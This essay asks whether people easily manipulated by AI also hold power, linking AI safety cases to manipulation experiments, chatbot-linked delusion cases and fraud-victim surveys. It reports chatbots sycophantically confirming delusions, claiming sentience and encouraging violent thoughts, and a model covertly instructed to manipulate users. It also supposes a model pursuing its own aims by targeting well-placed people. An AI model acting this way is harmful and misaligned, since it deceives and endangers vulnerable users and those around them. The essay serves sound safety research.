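# Do the people most easily manipulated by AI also hold positions of power?

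## Why the overlap between susceptibility and leverage matters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can change what people believe and do. Some people resist nearly every attempt to talk them into something harmful, while others are, at least for a time, easier to persuade. A small number of people control large sums of money, secrets, laws or dangerous equipment. The overlap between easily persuaded people and powerful people matters to AI safety because developers partly justify releasing a model by arguing that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A model that is weak on its own may be more dangerous if it can persuade a powerful person to act for it.

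### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Six British industries already use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer names the outcomes that must not happen and argues that each is unlikely enough. The paper defines a catastrophe as devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and gives 0.1% over the period of use as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

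They sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and illustrate them with reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail (control), may not be someone who steals (trustworthiness), or may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond (deference). An inability argument holds that an AI system is safe because it could not cause a stated harm even if it tried.

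Developers support this argument with tests. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists the strategies by which a model or its users could bring about the bad outcome. It then designs "proxy tasks", which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails the task could not carry out the real strategy. For a biological weapon, the proxy might be a set of exam questions on weapon development. Engineers also train the model on worked examples of the task, in case it can do more than it has shown. If the model still fails, and the red team has not overlooked a better strategy, the developer concludes that the model cannot cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues rate such tests as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but expect them to stop working as models improve, because a model that could do half of all cognitive work would probably pass some of them.

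OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the Astra model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to cause severe harm. Full safety cases are still rare, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, calls them an "aspirational north star". Arguments from inability, however, are in routine use. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability thresholds counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities to contribute much to severe harm. Google requires a safety case only once a model reaches a critical threshold.

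### Why persuasion is a gap

Clymer and colleagues illustrate their method with three threats, which they say are not a complete list: terrorists who get a weapon recipe from a chatbot, AI systems that earn money and copy themselves across the internet, and AI systems that steal the files of a more powerful model. The terrorists are the only human accomplices in these examples, and they wanted the weapon before they used the chatbot, so none of the examples involves a model persuading someone to do harm.

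Developers have since begun to treat persuasion as a danger in its own right. Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas. But persuasion is hard to measure with proxy tasks. Failing an exam on weapon development reflects only the model's abilities, whereas failing to persuade someone also depends on that person, and the next person may respond differently. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will respond in ways too rare to appear in any test.

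Clymer and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call "black swans", where a model misbehaves on inputs that are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. They raise it as a difficulty for trustworthiness arguments. With persuasion, it is the user who is rare, and the difficulty applies to inability arguments as well.

How much harm the rare susceptible user can cause depends on what that person is able to do. Someone who controls only his own savings can ruin himself and his family at a chatbot's prompting, which is a grave harm but not a catastrophe in the sense above, while someone with access to a collection of pathogens might cause one.

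### Terms

A *susceptible person* is someone who, in a given period, would adopt harmful beliefs or take harmful actions if prompted by a persuader whom most people would resist. The definition includes a period because a person's susceptibility can change within months.

*Leverage* is the amount of harm a person could do or enable through money, authority, access or expertise. A *well-placed person* is someone whose leverage exceeds a stated threshold. Statistics about well-placed people mean little without that threshold, because far more people could cost their employer a million dollars than could start a war.

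The *overlap ratio*, *r*, is the share of people who are both susceptible and well-placed, divided by the share expected if the two traits were unrelated. Suppose one person in 100 is susceptible and one in 1,000 is well-placed. If the traits were unrelated, ten people in every million would have both. If the true figure were two, *r* would be 0.2. An *r* of 1 means the traits are unrelated, and a value below 1 means they occur together less often than expected by chance.

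Whether a persuader can cause a disaster also depends on exposure, vetting and checks. *Exposure* is how much, how privately and on what subjects a person talks with an AI system. *Vetting* is screening people before or while they hold a position, as with a security clearance. *Checks* are the rules and colleagues that can stop a person from acting on a decision, such as a required second signature on a payment.

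### The reassuring view and the worried one

The reassuring view is that few easily manipulated people gain power, and that institutions can contain those who do. Money, rank and access go mostly to people who have shown some judgment over many years, and someone who falls for one pitch after another will usually lose the money or the job before the stakes get very high. Severe susceptibility often comes with illness or isolation, which also make it hard to run anything. Employers vet the people who handle secrets and dangerous materials. Powerful people are busy, have staff to answer their questions, and have little time for long private conversations with a chatbot. If one of them gets a mad idea anyway, they need others to carry it out, such as a second signatory for a large payment or a majority for a law. Nobody designed these arrangements with AI in mind, but institutions have long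 had to survive deluded, drunk, bribed and blackmailed officeholders, so one more source of bad ideas may not change much.

Google says that models reaching its manipulation threshold do not need costlier protection because the harm happens more slowly and because of the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse.

On the worried view, people rise for reasons that have little to do with resisting manipulation. Success in banking can make a banker surer of his judgment in matters he knows nothing about, and as he rises, fewer colleagues will tell him he is wrong. Someone with a secret job cannot tell friends about an odd new acquaintance's questions. Powerful people also experience bereavement, divorce, debt and mania, and a background check from four years ago will have missed anything that has happened since. Anyone who wants a particular outcome, whether a criminal with a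 chatbot or a model pursuing some aim of its own, would focus on the few people who can deliver it. Even if the reassuring view is right about nearly everybody in a position of power, manipulating one exception may be enough to bring about that outcome.

Both sides can accept that *r* is below 1. They disagree about how far below, and about what stops the people who have both susceptibility and leverage from causing harm. An *r* of 0.1 would mean that the two traits occur together remarkably rarely compared with chance, but a tenth of the dangerous pairings that chance predicts would still exist.

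### Four claims that can fail separately

The reassuring view is really a bundle, and evidence against one part of it may leave the others standing.

- **Low leverage among the susceptible.** The people whom a chatbot could lead into harm mostly lack money, authority, access and expertise. Records of patients and fraud victims bear on this directly. So do experiments on whether politicians and consultants are any harder to mislead than other people.
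- **Vetting.** Screening keeps susceptible people out of sensitive positions, or removes them when they become susceptible. Google counts on it in its own offices: it judges background checks and access restrictions sufficient, for now, against misuse of its models by insiders. A cleared employee who hands secrets to a stranger online is the kind of case that tells against it.
- **Low exposure.** Well-placed people do not talk with AI systems at length, in private, about the things they have power over. How officials and their staff use chatbots is a matter of record, at least in part.
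- **Checks.** Even a persuaded person cannot complete the harmful act alone. The failure to look for here is someone senior enough to wave the controls aside, or an act, such as passing on a secret, that needs no second person.

Low leverage and vetting determine *r*. Exposure and checks apply to whatever overlap is left, so the four work like filters in a row, and one can fail without causing a disaster. But they are not independent. A lonely or sleepless official may talk to a chatbot more and also stop mentioning his plans to the colleagues who would have objected, which weakens two filters at once.

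All four claims are about people and institutions, not the model. In the robber story, an inability argument holds even if nobody guards the diamond. But a developer who counts on a bank's second signature is relying on a guard whom the developer neither hired nor supervises. The framework of Clymer and colleagues includes a separate step in which the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting in which people will use the system. The reassuring claims belong in that step and need their own evidence.

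### Why company tests do not settle it

Developers test persuasion on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants came from crowd-work platforms, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some judged a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and some chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards slanted towards one side. The others talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and it had covert instructions to push one side. In half of these conversations the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, and in the other half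 they prohibited making up facts or deceiving. Everyone then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus.

The model changed people's minds most about money. Among participants whose first choice of fund went against the model's goal, 65% switched sides after talking with the model when it had manipulative instructions, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. This is an odds ratio of 3.4. The odds ratio was 2.1 for public policy and 1.4 for health, where the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Behaviour changed less than opinion. After the manipulative conversations, 62% staked their bonus on the chosen funds, compared with 52% after the cards.

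In the policy experiments, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions changed opinions about equally often. A developer therefore cannot judge how persuasive a model is by counting manipulative sentences in its transcripts.

These effects on ordinary people are substantial, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the most easily manipulated people also hold power. An odds ratio describes a group, not the individuals in it. The ratios for changing sides are based on how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, so someone who moved from 49 to 51 counts as much as someone who gave up a firm conviction. About 6,800 participants talked with the model, so a reaction that one person in 100,000 would have was most likely absent from the data. The closing questionnaire covered such things as AI literacy,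 trust in AI and financial knowledge, but not participants' jobs or authority, and no one could lose more than a few dollars.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that their experiments involve no real-world harm, and they leave the study of how vulnerable populations might be exploited to future work. In the company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and that the team is looking for ethical ways to test situations in which users might be more susceptible. Such tests will be limited, because no ethics board would let researchers find people at their most fragile, put something dangerous within their reach and have a model try to manipulate them.

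A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as the likely result. On a plain reading, a model that completely overturns the judgment of one user in a million but leaves nearly everyone else unmoved doesn't do this "systematically", so it would stay below the threshold. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. Google also treats manipulation as misuse by a bad actor, which leaves out conversations that go wrong without anyone intending it. Evidence about those conversations has to come from harm that has already happened.

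## Who is affected in the worst recorded chatbot cases

Some people have lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. The press calls this "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis, and psychiatrists do not yet know how much of it the chatbots cause. Two chatbot companies have published figures on how often alarming conversations occur. Hospital notes, a support group's files and a few case reports describe some of the people affected, but contain far more about their illnesses than their jobs.

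### How common severe responses are

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models rate 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations that were irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The most relevant scale here is "reality distortion potential", a conversation's potential to leave the user with false beliefs. A conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, for instance by agreeing that there was a government plot, or if it supplied fabricated information.

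Severe potential for distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. This figure is based on Claude's replies, so it would include a user who didn't believe a fabricated answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that the user had adopted the false belief, such as acting on it in the real world. They found actual distortion in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 of the 1.5 million. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

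The researchers consider the figures for actual distortion likely lower bounds, because people who act on a chatbot's advice often don't come back to describe the result. The grades are also approximate. Over 95% of them fell within one step of a human rater's, but on a four-step scale, many cases graded severe could still be moderate, or the reverse. The data can also miss the gravest harms because malicious users were removed. Someone whom a chatbot had already talked into an attack might look malicious by the time he asked for help with it, and so be excluded.

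About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Someone in a position of power who only asks a chatbot about code or spreadsheets is much less exposed than one who also asks about their marriage.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, around 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people belong to both groups. OpenAI warns that a system for detecting such rare events has to tolerate some false alarms, and these can outnumber the real cases. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test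 will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. The figures also include people who were already psychotic when they first used ChatGPT, and people to whom the chatbot responded well. They measure distress, which overlaps with susceptibility to persuasion but is not the same.

### Why a rate per conversation is not a rate per person

Suppose that 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and that eight of the 10,000 conversations go badly wrong, which is 0.08%. If one unhappy person had all eight, 0.1% of the people were affected. If eight different people had one each, the share is 0.8%. In general:

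share of people affected = share of conversations affected × (average conversations per person ÷ average affected conversations per affected person)

Sharma and colleagues cannot supply the last of these numbers, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. The share of users affected can be several times the share of messages. In OpenAI's data, possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users. For emotional attachment, the shares were 0.03% and 0.15%.

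Slow changes are also hard to see in a single transcript. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the safety of chatbots for mental health, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. OpenAI has acknowledged that signs of risk can be "spread across messages". A person could go from curiosity to conviction over forty conversations without any one of them looking severe.

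A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07%. If they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%. The true share must be somewhere between, and with so many users, the gap represents a very large number of people. A small, stable group of very ill people would probably include few in senior jobs, whereas a changing group of people having a bad week could include almost anyone.

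Neither company's figures contain anything about users' work, education or income.

### Patients in hospital records

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the records for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes by hand. The notes of 28 patients, 0.013% of the total, described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse.

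Of these 28 patients, 19 were male. The median age was 27.5, though the oldest patient was 66. Most had some psychiatric history: 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. For 17 patients, this was the first episode of psychosis, but at least 14 of those 17 had taken psychiatric medication, since only three patients in the whole group had not. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

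Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). She says early psychosis is confusing and people in that phase are "hungry for answers". A chatbot will give them answers at any hour.

Bergson and colleagues report age, sex, race and clinical history, but not work, education or income. The patients' youth is some evidence that they held little power, since few people run anything large at 27. The high share of first episodes would make vetting harder. Asking these 17 people about past psychosis would have identified none of them, although asking about psychiatric treatment in general would have identified most.

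The researchers' 0.013% is probably close to OpenAI's 0.01% only by coincidence, though they remark that it fits with OpenAI's figures, because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages.

*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar search by a Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. The team looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings in the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The notes of 126 patients contained one of these words. The researchers saw possible harm in 38 cases, most often worsened delusions (11 patients). Others had used a chatbot to look up methods of self-harm or to count calories obsessively. Another 32 patients had used one in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about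 their symptoms or finding company.

The Danish study included only psychiatric patients, so it cannot show how often healthy people are affected. Petrova's account contains nothing about work, education or income. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors in the region did not routinely ask about chatbots and recorded only what patients happened to mention.

There is one hint about income. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a press release about a test of three versions of ChatGPT, notes that people at risk of psychosis "may be overrepresented among the economically disadvantaged". If so, this would push *r*, the overlap ratio, below 1 for this kind of susceptibility. But the remark is about psychosis risk in general, and the test measured the chatbots' replies, not users' finances.

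### The support group and the chat logs

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who have suffered psychological harm while using AI. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded it after a family member had such an experience. By May 2026 it had gathered 414 cases in 31 countries, according to a BBC report by Stephanie Hegarty that Hiru News republished. The report does not break the cases down by occupation, education, income or earlier illness.

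A few members have told their own stories, and they had ordinary jobs. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, was featured in a Michigan Public (2026) article on people turning to each other for support. He had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for things like weight-loss tips. In May 2025 he asked it a question about pi, and it was soon telling him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

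The closest look at the conversations themselves is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), by a team based largely at Stanford. The team analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They defined 28 behaviours of users or chatbots and had a language model check every message for them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

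The study contains little information about who these people were. Some filled in an online survey that included a few optional questions, such as their age and gender. The Human Line Project passed on logs from others after removing identifying details, and included no demographic data. Moore and colleagues describe what the participants believed and did, such as one who tried to found a church and wrote as a prophet, but these descriptions are not enough to tell whether any of them held a position of authority.

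The logs average about 20,600 messages per person, including the chatbot's. An expert interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) also lists as risk factors conversations of thousands of messages, believing the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps speaking to it aloud. If delusions usually take thousands of messages to develop, the claim of low exposure looks stronger. But Moore and colleagues selected people with severe, drawn-out experiences, and some of the cases below developed much faster.

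### People with training or standing

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California with no history of psychosis or mania. She had worked with large language models, though not chatbots, and understood well how they work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, for which she took a stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using ChatGPT. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

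ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was at the edge of something. After another night awake with the chatbot, she entered a psychiatric hospital believing that she could communicate with him, and stayed seven days. Three months later, after she lost more sleep, the delusion returned and she spent three days in hospital. Pierre and colleagues conclude from her logs that the chatbot helped the first delusion to form, but note that the second arose largely without its encouragement.

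The case report does not describe any use she made of her position or any harm to a patient. But her job as a clinician contributed to the episode because it involved the sleepless shift, and her technical knowledge did not protect her. Demanding jobs often involve long hours and broken sleep, so people with more leverage may also be more susceptible in this respect.

The BBC interviewed a neurologist in Japan, whom it called Taka, a father of three with no history of delusions. He started discussing his work with ChatGPT in April 2025 and became convinced he had invented a groundbreaking medical app. In logs that the BBC saw, the chatbot called him a "revolutionary thinker" and urged him to build it. By June he had begun to believe he could read minds. One afternoon he behaved so manically at work that his boss sent him home. On the train he thought there was a bomb in his backpack. He left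 his luggage in a toilet at Tokyo Station and alerted the police, who found nothing dangerous. At home he attacked his wife and tried to rape her. Police arrested him, and he spent two months in hospital.

Taka says that ChatGPT confirmed there was a bomb and told him where to leave it, but the logs he shared do not cover the train journey. His profession shaped his first delusion, which was about a medical invention, and his expertise may have made the chatbot's praise easier to believe. The BBC reports no harm to his patients, but it doesn't say how he treated them during the weeks he worked while unwell.

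The third person held no position of power but tried to reach people who did. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes the Danish case of a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. He contacted several politicians about this. His behaviour grew erratic, and he entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

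The case summary reports no effect on the politicians, but his attempt shows a path to harm that *r* leaves out. A susceptible person does not need leverage if he can persuade somebody who has it. A politician would probably throw away a stranger's letter about the stock market, but might listen to the same idea from a trusted adviser.

An investor whose venture capital firm had backed OpenAI probably had the most leverage of the four. In July 2025 he posted a video and screenshots of ChatGPT's output on X, describing a hidden, non-governmental system that he said had targeted him. The news site Futurism reported that others in the technology industry were alarmed and worried for him. The posts and the reaction to them are not a diagnosis, and outsiders cannot tell what part ChatGPT played. Venture capitalists invest other people's money, but the coverage was about what he told a large audience,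 not about any investment.

How many of these four people count as well-placed depends on the threshold. If the threshold is being able to kill or badly injure several people through one's work, the neurologist meets it and the Californian may. If it is controlling millions in other people's money, the investor presumably meets it. None of the four comes near the catastrophe threshold that Clymer and colleagues use.

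### How far the harm spread

In most of these cases, the harm was limited to the person and their family. Where it threatened to reach others, the person used means available to anyone. Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland whom the BBC also interviewed, began talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and became hooked after his cat died. Within about two weeks, Grok had convinced him that people were coming to kill him, and he went out at three in the morning with a hammer. The street was empty, but he says that if a van had been parked there, he would have smashed its windscreen. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues came to believe they had to kill OpenAI employees, and later died by suicide. Tangermann writes in *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself* that chatbots have been implicated in at least one murder.

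These are serious harms to other people, but nobody in these cases used an office, a budget or privileged access to do large-scale damage. This fits the reassuring view, and so does the way several of the cases ended. Severe illness tends to take away a person's power because others can see it. Someone with full-blown mania talks too fast, sleeps too little and alarms colleagues. Taka's boss sent him home, the Californian was in hospital within hours of her sleepless night with the chatbot, and the investor's peers reacted in public.

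However, this does not happen at once. Taka spent weeks believing false things about himself before that afternoon at work, and the Danish student's mania took eight weeks to develop. Some delusions are also less conspicuous. Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because a delusion is a fixed false belief, whereas psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations, disorganised speech and trouble functioning. People with one such belief and no other symptoms, such as a vice-president who privately thinks that a chatbot is conscious and needs protection, might keep their jobs and their authority to sign documents for a long time.

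People can also be susceptible without being ill. The users in the Claude data who sent messages they regretted would have looked normal to everyone around them. Some harmful acts, such as copying a file or approving a transfer, take only minutes, so warning signs would help only if they appeared before the act.

The recorded cases are also a poor guide to how visible deliberate manipulation would be, because as far as anyone knows, nobody was steering these conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion came mostly from sycophantic agreement, which users typically sought out and built on. One user ended up cast as a prophet and another as a stock-market genius. Someone who wanted a particular outcome from an official would have good reason to keep that official calm, rested and in office.

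### Who is missing from the records

Each source misses some people. The hospital studies include a case only if the patient came to that hospital and mentioned a chatbot, and a clinician recorded it. A wealthy or prominent person might see a private psychiatrist instead, or not mention the chatbot. The support group hears from people who have realised that something went wrong, or from their relatives. Someone who still believes the chatbot has no reason to join, and a senior official may be reluctant to tell a group of strangers what happened.

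Press reports, by contrast, probably include too many prominent people, because journalists are more likely to cover an investor's strange posts than a warehouse worker's. They are also weaker evidence on earlier illness. Pierre and colleagues point out that when the media describe someone as previously healthy, a careful clinical history might have revealed an undiagnosed disorder, drug use or a recent trauma. The press stories, the support group's cases and the Stanford logs also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Some of the BBC's interviewees belong to the Human Line Project, which supplied logs to Moore and colleagues, and some participants in that study had already appeared in prominent news stories.

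Even a perfect sample of this size would provide little evidence about the most powerful people. If one person in 1,000 is well-placed, and being well-placed is unrelated to susceptibility (so *r* is 1), the expected number of well-placed people is 0.03 among the 28 Vanderbilt patients and 0.4 among the Human Line Project's 414 cases. Even the larger collection would have about a two-in-three chance of including none. The absence of generals and central bankers from these collections is therefore likely whether or not power protects people.

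The same records could be informative if the threshold were lowered to count one person in 100 as well-placed. About four of the 414 people would then be expected to qualify if *r* were 1, and finding none would be real evidence that *r* is below 1. But somebody would first have to record their occupations. At the threshold of one in 1,000, rejecting an *r* of 1 with the usual 95% confidence would take about 3,000 cases with known occupations and no well-placed person among them.

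## What surveys of fraud victims show about wealth and education

Fraud is the best-measured case of strangers talking people into things that harm them. Researchers have recorded fraud victims' income and education for decades, partly to work out whom to warn. The hospital notes and chat logs lack this information. Fraud surveys include little about victims' authority or access, but they can show whether money and schooling protect people from manipulation.

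### Investment victims and lottery victims

The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006) covers fraudsters as well as victims. The foundation, now called the FINRA Foundation, belonged to the American brokerage industry's own regulator. Law enforcement agencies gave its researchers recordings of fraudsters' calls. The agencies had taken over the phone lines of elderly people whom fraudsters kept calling, and investigators answered, posing as the victim.

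The researchers coded 128 transcripts and counted 1,103 uses of persuasion tactics, an average of 8.6 per transcript. The most common tactic was offering the prospect of riches (248 uses), followed by making the offer seem rare (168). Investment fraudsters tended to call several times, spend much of the conversation on the target's personal life, and use what they learned to shape the pitch. One fraudster told the researchers that he began each call to a devout woman with fifteen minutes of prayer.

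The team then surveyed 165 people who had verifiably lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud, and 150 randomly selected adults over 45 who had not. The investment victims did better than the non-victims on eight questions about topics such as bond prices and compound interest, although the researchers had expected them to know less about finance.

| | Investment-fraud victims | Non-victims | Lottery-fraud victims |
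|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions answered correctly | 58% | 41% | 32% |
| College degree | 69% | 37% | 24% |
| Income under $30,000 | 26% | 44% | 62% |
| Married or living as married | 69% | 45% | 31% |
| Over 75 | no significant difference | 27% | 38% |

If we use a college degree as a proxy for being well-placed and these victims as a proxy for susceptible people, the overlap ratio *r* is about 1.9 for investment fraud (69% divided by 37%) and about 0.6 for lottery fraud. So *r* can be above or below 1 in the same population, depending on what the persuader is selling. A degree is far too low a threshold for these ratios to tell us anything about catastrophes.

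The study included only about 70 investment victims, drawn from non-random lists, and 78% of the non-victims contacted refused to take part. The victims also answered the questions after their loss, which may have led some of them to learn about bonds. A fairer comparison is with 73 non-victims whom the researchers classed as likely active investors, based on traits such as having a degree and a retirement plan. They answered 48% of the questions correctly, and the gap between them and the investment victims narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). It is safer to conclude that financial knowledge did not protect people than that it put them in danger.

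The researchers offer three explanations. Victims may know enough but fail to apply it in the moment. A fraudster may praise the target's expertise, making the target embarrassed to ask basic questions. The researchers think the third explanation is the most plausible, which is that knowing how bonds work doesn't help anyone recognise persuasion. The explanation about praise is the most worrying for people in senior positions, because they have more expertise to praise. ChatGPT's praise for the Japanese neurologist's medical app may have worked the same way.

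Both groups of victims had also been through more hardship than the non-victims. Among investment victims, 23% had recently lost a job, compared with 9% of non-victims. Among lottery victims, 35% had lost a spouse or partner, compared with 9% of non-victims. The fraud may have caused some of the financial troubles on the researchers' list, but it is very unlikely to have caused the bereavements.

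### Active investors and repeat victims

*Survey Identifies Common Traits in Victims of Investment Fraud*, published in 2017 by AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, compared 214 known victims with 814 investors. Everyone in the comparison group held taxable assets outside a retirement account, so having money to invest cannot by itself explain the differences. The victims were more likely to be older, male, married and military veterans. AARP does not list income or education among the differences, although it describes the victims in earlier surveys as richer and better educated than average. One would expect this if wealth matters mainly because it makes people more likely to invest.

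The larger differences were in attitudes and habits. AARP reports that 42% of victims made five or more investment decisions a year, compared with 11% of the other investors. Among victims, 60% considered acquiring money one of life's most important achievements, compared with 41% of the others, and 48% thought the most profitable investments were often unregulated, compared with 30%. Victims were also more willing to take risks, and none of these traits would rule someone out of running a company.

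DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Do older adults' "routine activities" increase fraud risk?*, studied a very different group for the FINRA Foundation. American postal inspectors had identified people who replied to fraudulent letters in 2022 and 2023, and 905 of them completed a survey. The respondents' average age was 75, a third were widowed, and a third had no education beyond high school. Almost half had lost money to a prize or grant fraud in the year before the survey.

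The study compared people who had fallen for many kinds of fraud with those who had fallen for few or none in the past year. It had no group of non-victims. Those who had fallen for more kinds were older, lonelier and more willing to take financial risks, and more of them would have struggled to pay an unexpected $2,000 bill. They were also more likely to open all their post and answer calls from unknown numbers. Once the researchers accounted for such traits, income and education made no clear difference.

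People who would struggle to find $2,000 have little financial power, which fits the reassuring view. The findings on loneliness fit it less well. Feeling lonely had a clear effect, but living alone, seeing few people and rarely asking for advice on money did not. A minister with a full diary and a large staff can also feel lonely. However, DeLiema and colleagues asked about trusted friends and relatives, not professional advisers with a duty to object.

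### Different pitches, different victims

The link between age and reported fraud losses also depends on the type of scam. In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, compares fraud reports from people over and under 60, adjusting for the size of each group. The older group was five times as likely to report losing money to a tech-support scam, in which the caller offers to fix a computer problem that does not exist, and nearly three times as likely to report losing money to a prize or lottery scam. It was much less likely to report a loss to investment or job scams, and less likely to report a fraud loss overall.

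An August briefing from the FTC (2025) describes how fake security alerts exploit older people's vigilance about their savings by persuading them to move the money to "protect" it. Financial Planning's *Seniors more at risk of losing fortunes than previously thought* describes a study by the FINRA Foundation and Rush University Medical Center in which even older people without cognitive impairment were vulnerable to scams.

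Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola review this research in a chapter of *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World* (Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus, 2017) and conclude that there is no single profile of a fraud victim. It follows that a person's resistance to one pitch is weak evidence that they will resist the next. For example, a finance minister who throws away lottery scam letters might still believe a chatbot that praises his economic theory.

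### Who gets the offer, and who believes it

The high share of graduates among investment victims does not show that graduates are easier to fool. Fraudsters may simply contact them more:

chance of becoming a victim = chance of receiving a fraudulent offer × chance of accepting it once received

If 40% of rich people and 20% of poor people receive a fraudulent offer, and a tenth of the recipients in each group accept, then 4% of the rich and 2% of the poor become victims. The two groups are still equally susceptible, because recipients in both are equally likely to accept.

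Kieffer and Mottola tried to separate exposure to fraudulent offers from susceptibility to them, using a survey of 1,721 Americans aged 40 and over, a tenth of whom had been victims of investment fraud. When they compared victims and non-victims on demographic traits alone, the odds of being a victim were 58% higher for people with household incomes of at least $50,000 and 42% higher for college graduates. Richer people and graduates also received more kinds of fraudulent offer. When they accounted for the number of kinds of offer people received, along with attitudes and financial knowledge, the difference for income shrank to 5% and the difference for education disappeared. Each additional kind of offer raised the odds by 85%.

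For investment fraud, richer people seem about as easy to deceive as anyone else, which would put *r* near 1. But the estimate's standard error is large enough that the richer group's odds could be anywhere from 30% lower to almost 60% higher. The adjustment may also remove too much, since someone who has already paid one fraudster may attract more of them or stay on the phone longer. Nearly half of the sample had an income of $50,000 or more, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about the richest or most powerful people.

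After these adjustments, each step up the financial knowledge scale was still associated with 19% higher odds of being a victim, which agrees with the NASD study.

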